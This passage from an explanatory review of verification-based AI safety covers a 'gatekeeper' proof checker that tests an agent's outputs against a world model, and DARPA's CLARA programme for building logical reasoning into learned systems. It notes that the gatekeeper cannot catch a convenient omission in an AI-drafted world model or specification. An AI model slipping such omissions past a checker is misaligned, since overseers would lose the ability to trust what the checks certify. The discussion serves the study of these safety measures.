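A gatekeeper avoids part of Long's problem because the proof checker only has to check the effects of the agent's outputs in the world model, which doesn't require a theory of how the agent thinks. But the model must include every way in which those outputs can affect the world. That is realistic when the outputs are a few power settings, and far from realistic when they are unrestricted text that people will read and act on. The gatekeeper also relies on AI to help write the world model and the specification, and a proof checker can't detect a convenient omission in either. Ammann lists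 how much the programme can gain from AI as an open question, because it depends on how aligned and reliable the AI systems are.

### CLARA builds logic into the system

*Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026) presents a programme from DARPA, the American defence research agency, that would combine machine learning with automated reasoning, which draws conclusions from explicit logical rules. CLARA's developers are supposed to build the learned parts on a logical foundation from the start. The gatekeeper, by contrast, can check a black-box agent from outside, although Dalrymple also planned to train agents that are easier to verify.

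Grosof's example of a guardrail is a rule that a military targeting system must not fire too close to a school bus. A conventional design would apply the rule as a filter after the learned system had chosen a target. Under CLARA, the rule would be part of the system's reasoning, and each conclusion would come with a proof that people without training in logic could follow. An existing program, DeepProbLog, shows that learning and rules can be combined, because it trains neural networks and probabilistic rules together.

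The first phase lasts 15 months and requires each team to combine at least one learned method with one reasoning method. The second lasts nine months and requires at least two learned methods. Every output must be verifiable, and the systems must make no more errors than the best existing ones. It is too early to judge whether a system can meet all these targets at once.

Like the gatekeeper, CLARA can prove only that a conclusion follows from its premises. If a learned detector fails to recognise the school bus, the rule has nothing to apply to. Building the logic in could still help engineers find the fault, because the proof would contain the statement that no bus was nearby.

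The mathematics that makes such systems fast enough assumes that some groups of statements are independent of each other. A complete table of probabilities for 600 true-or-false statements would need 2⁶⁰⁰ entries, more than any computer could store. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, 60 × 2¹⁰ = 61,440 entries are enough. But if one group describes the power supply and another the radio links, and the same storms can disable both, the smaller table underestimates the chance that both fail together, as with the paired safety checks on the grid.
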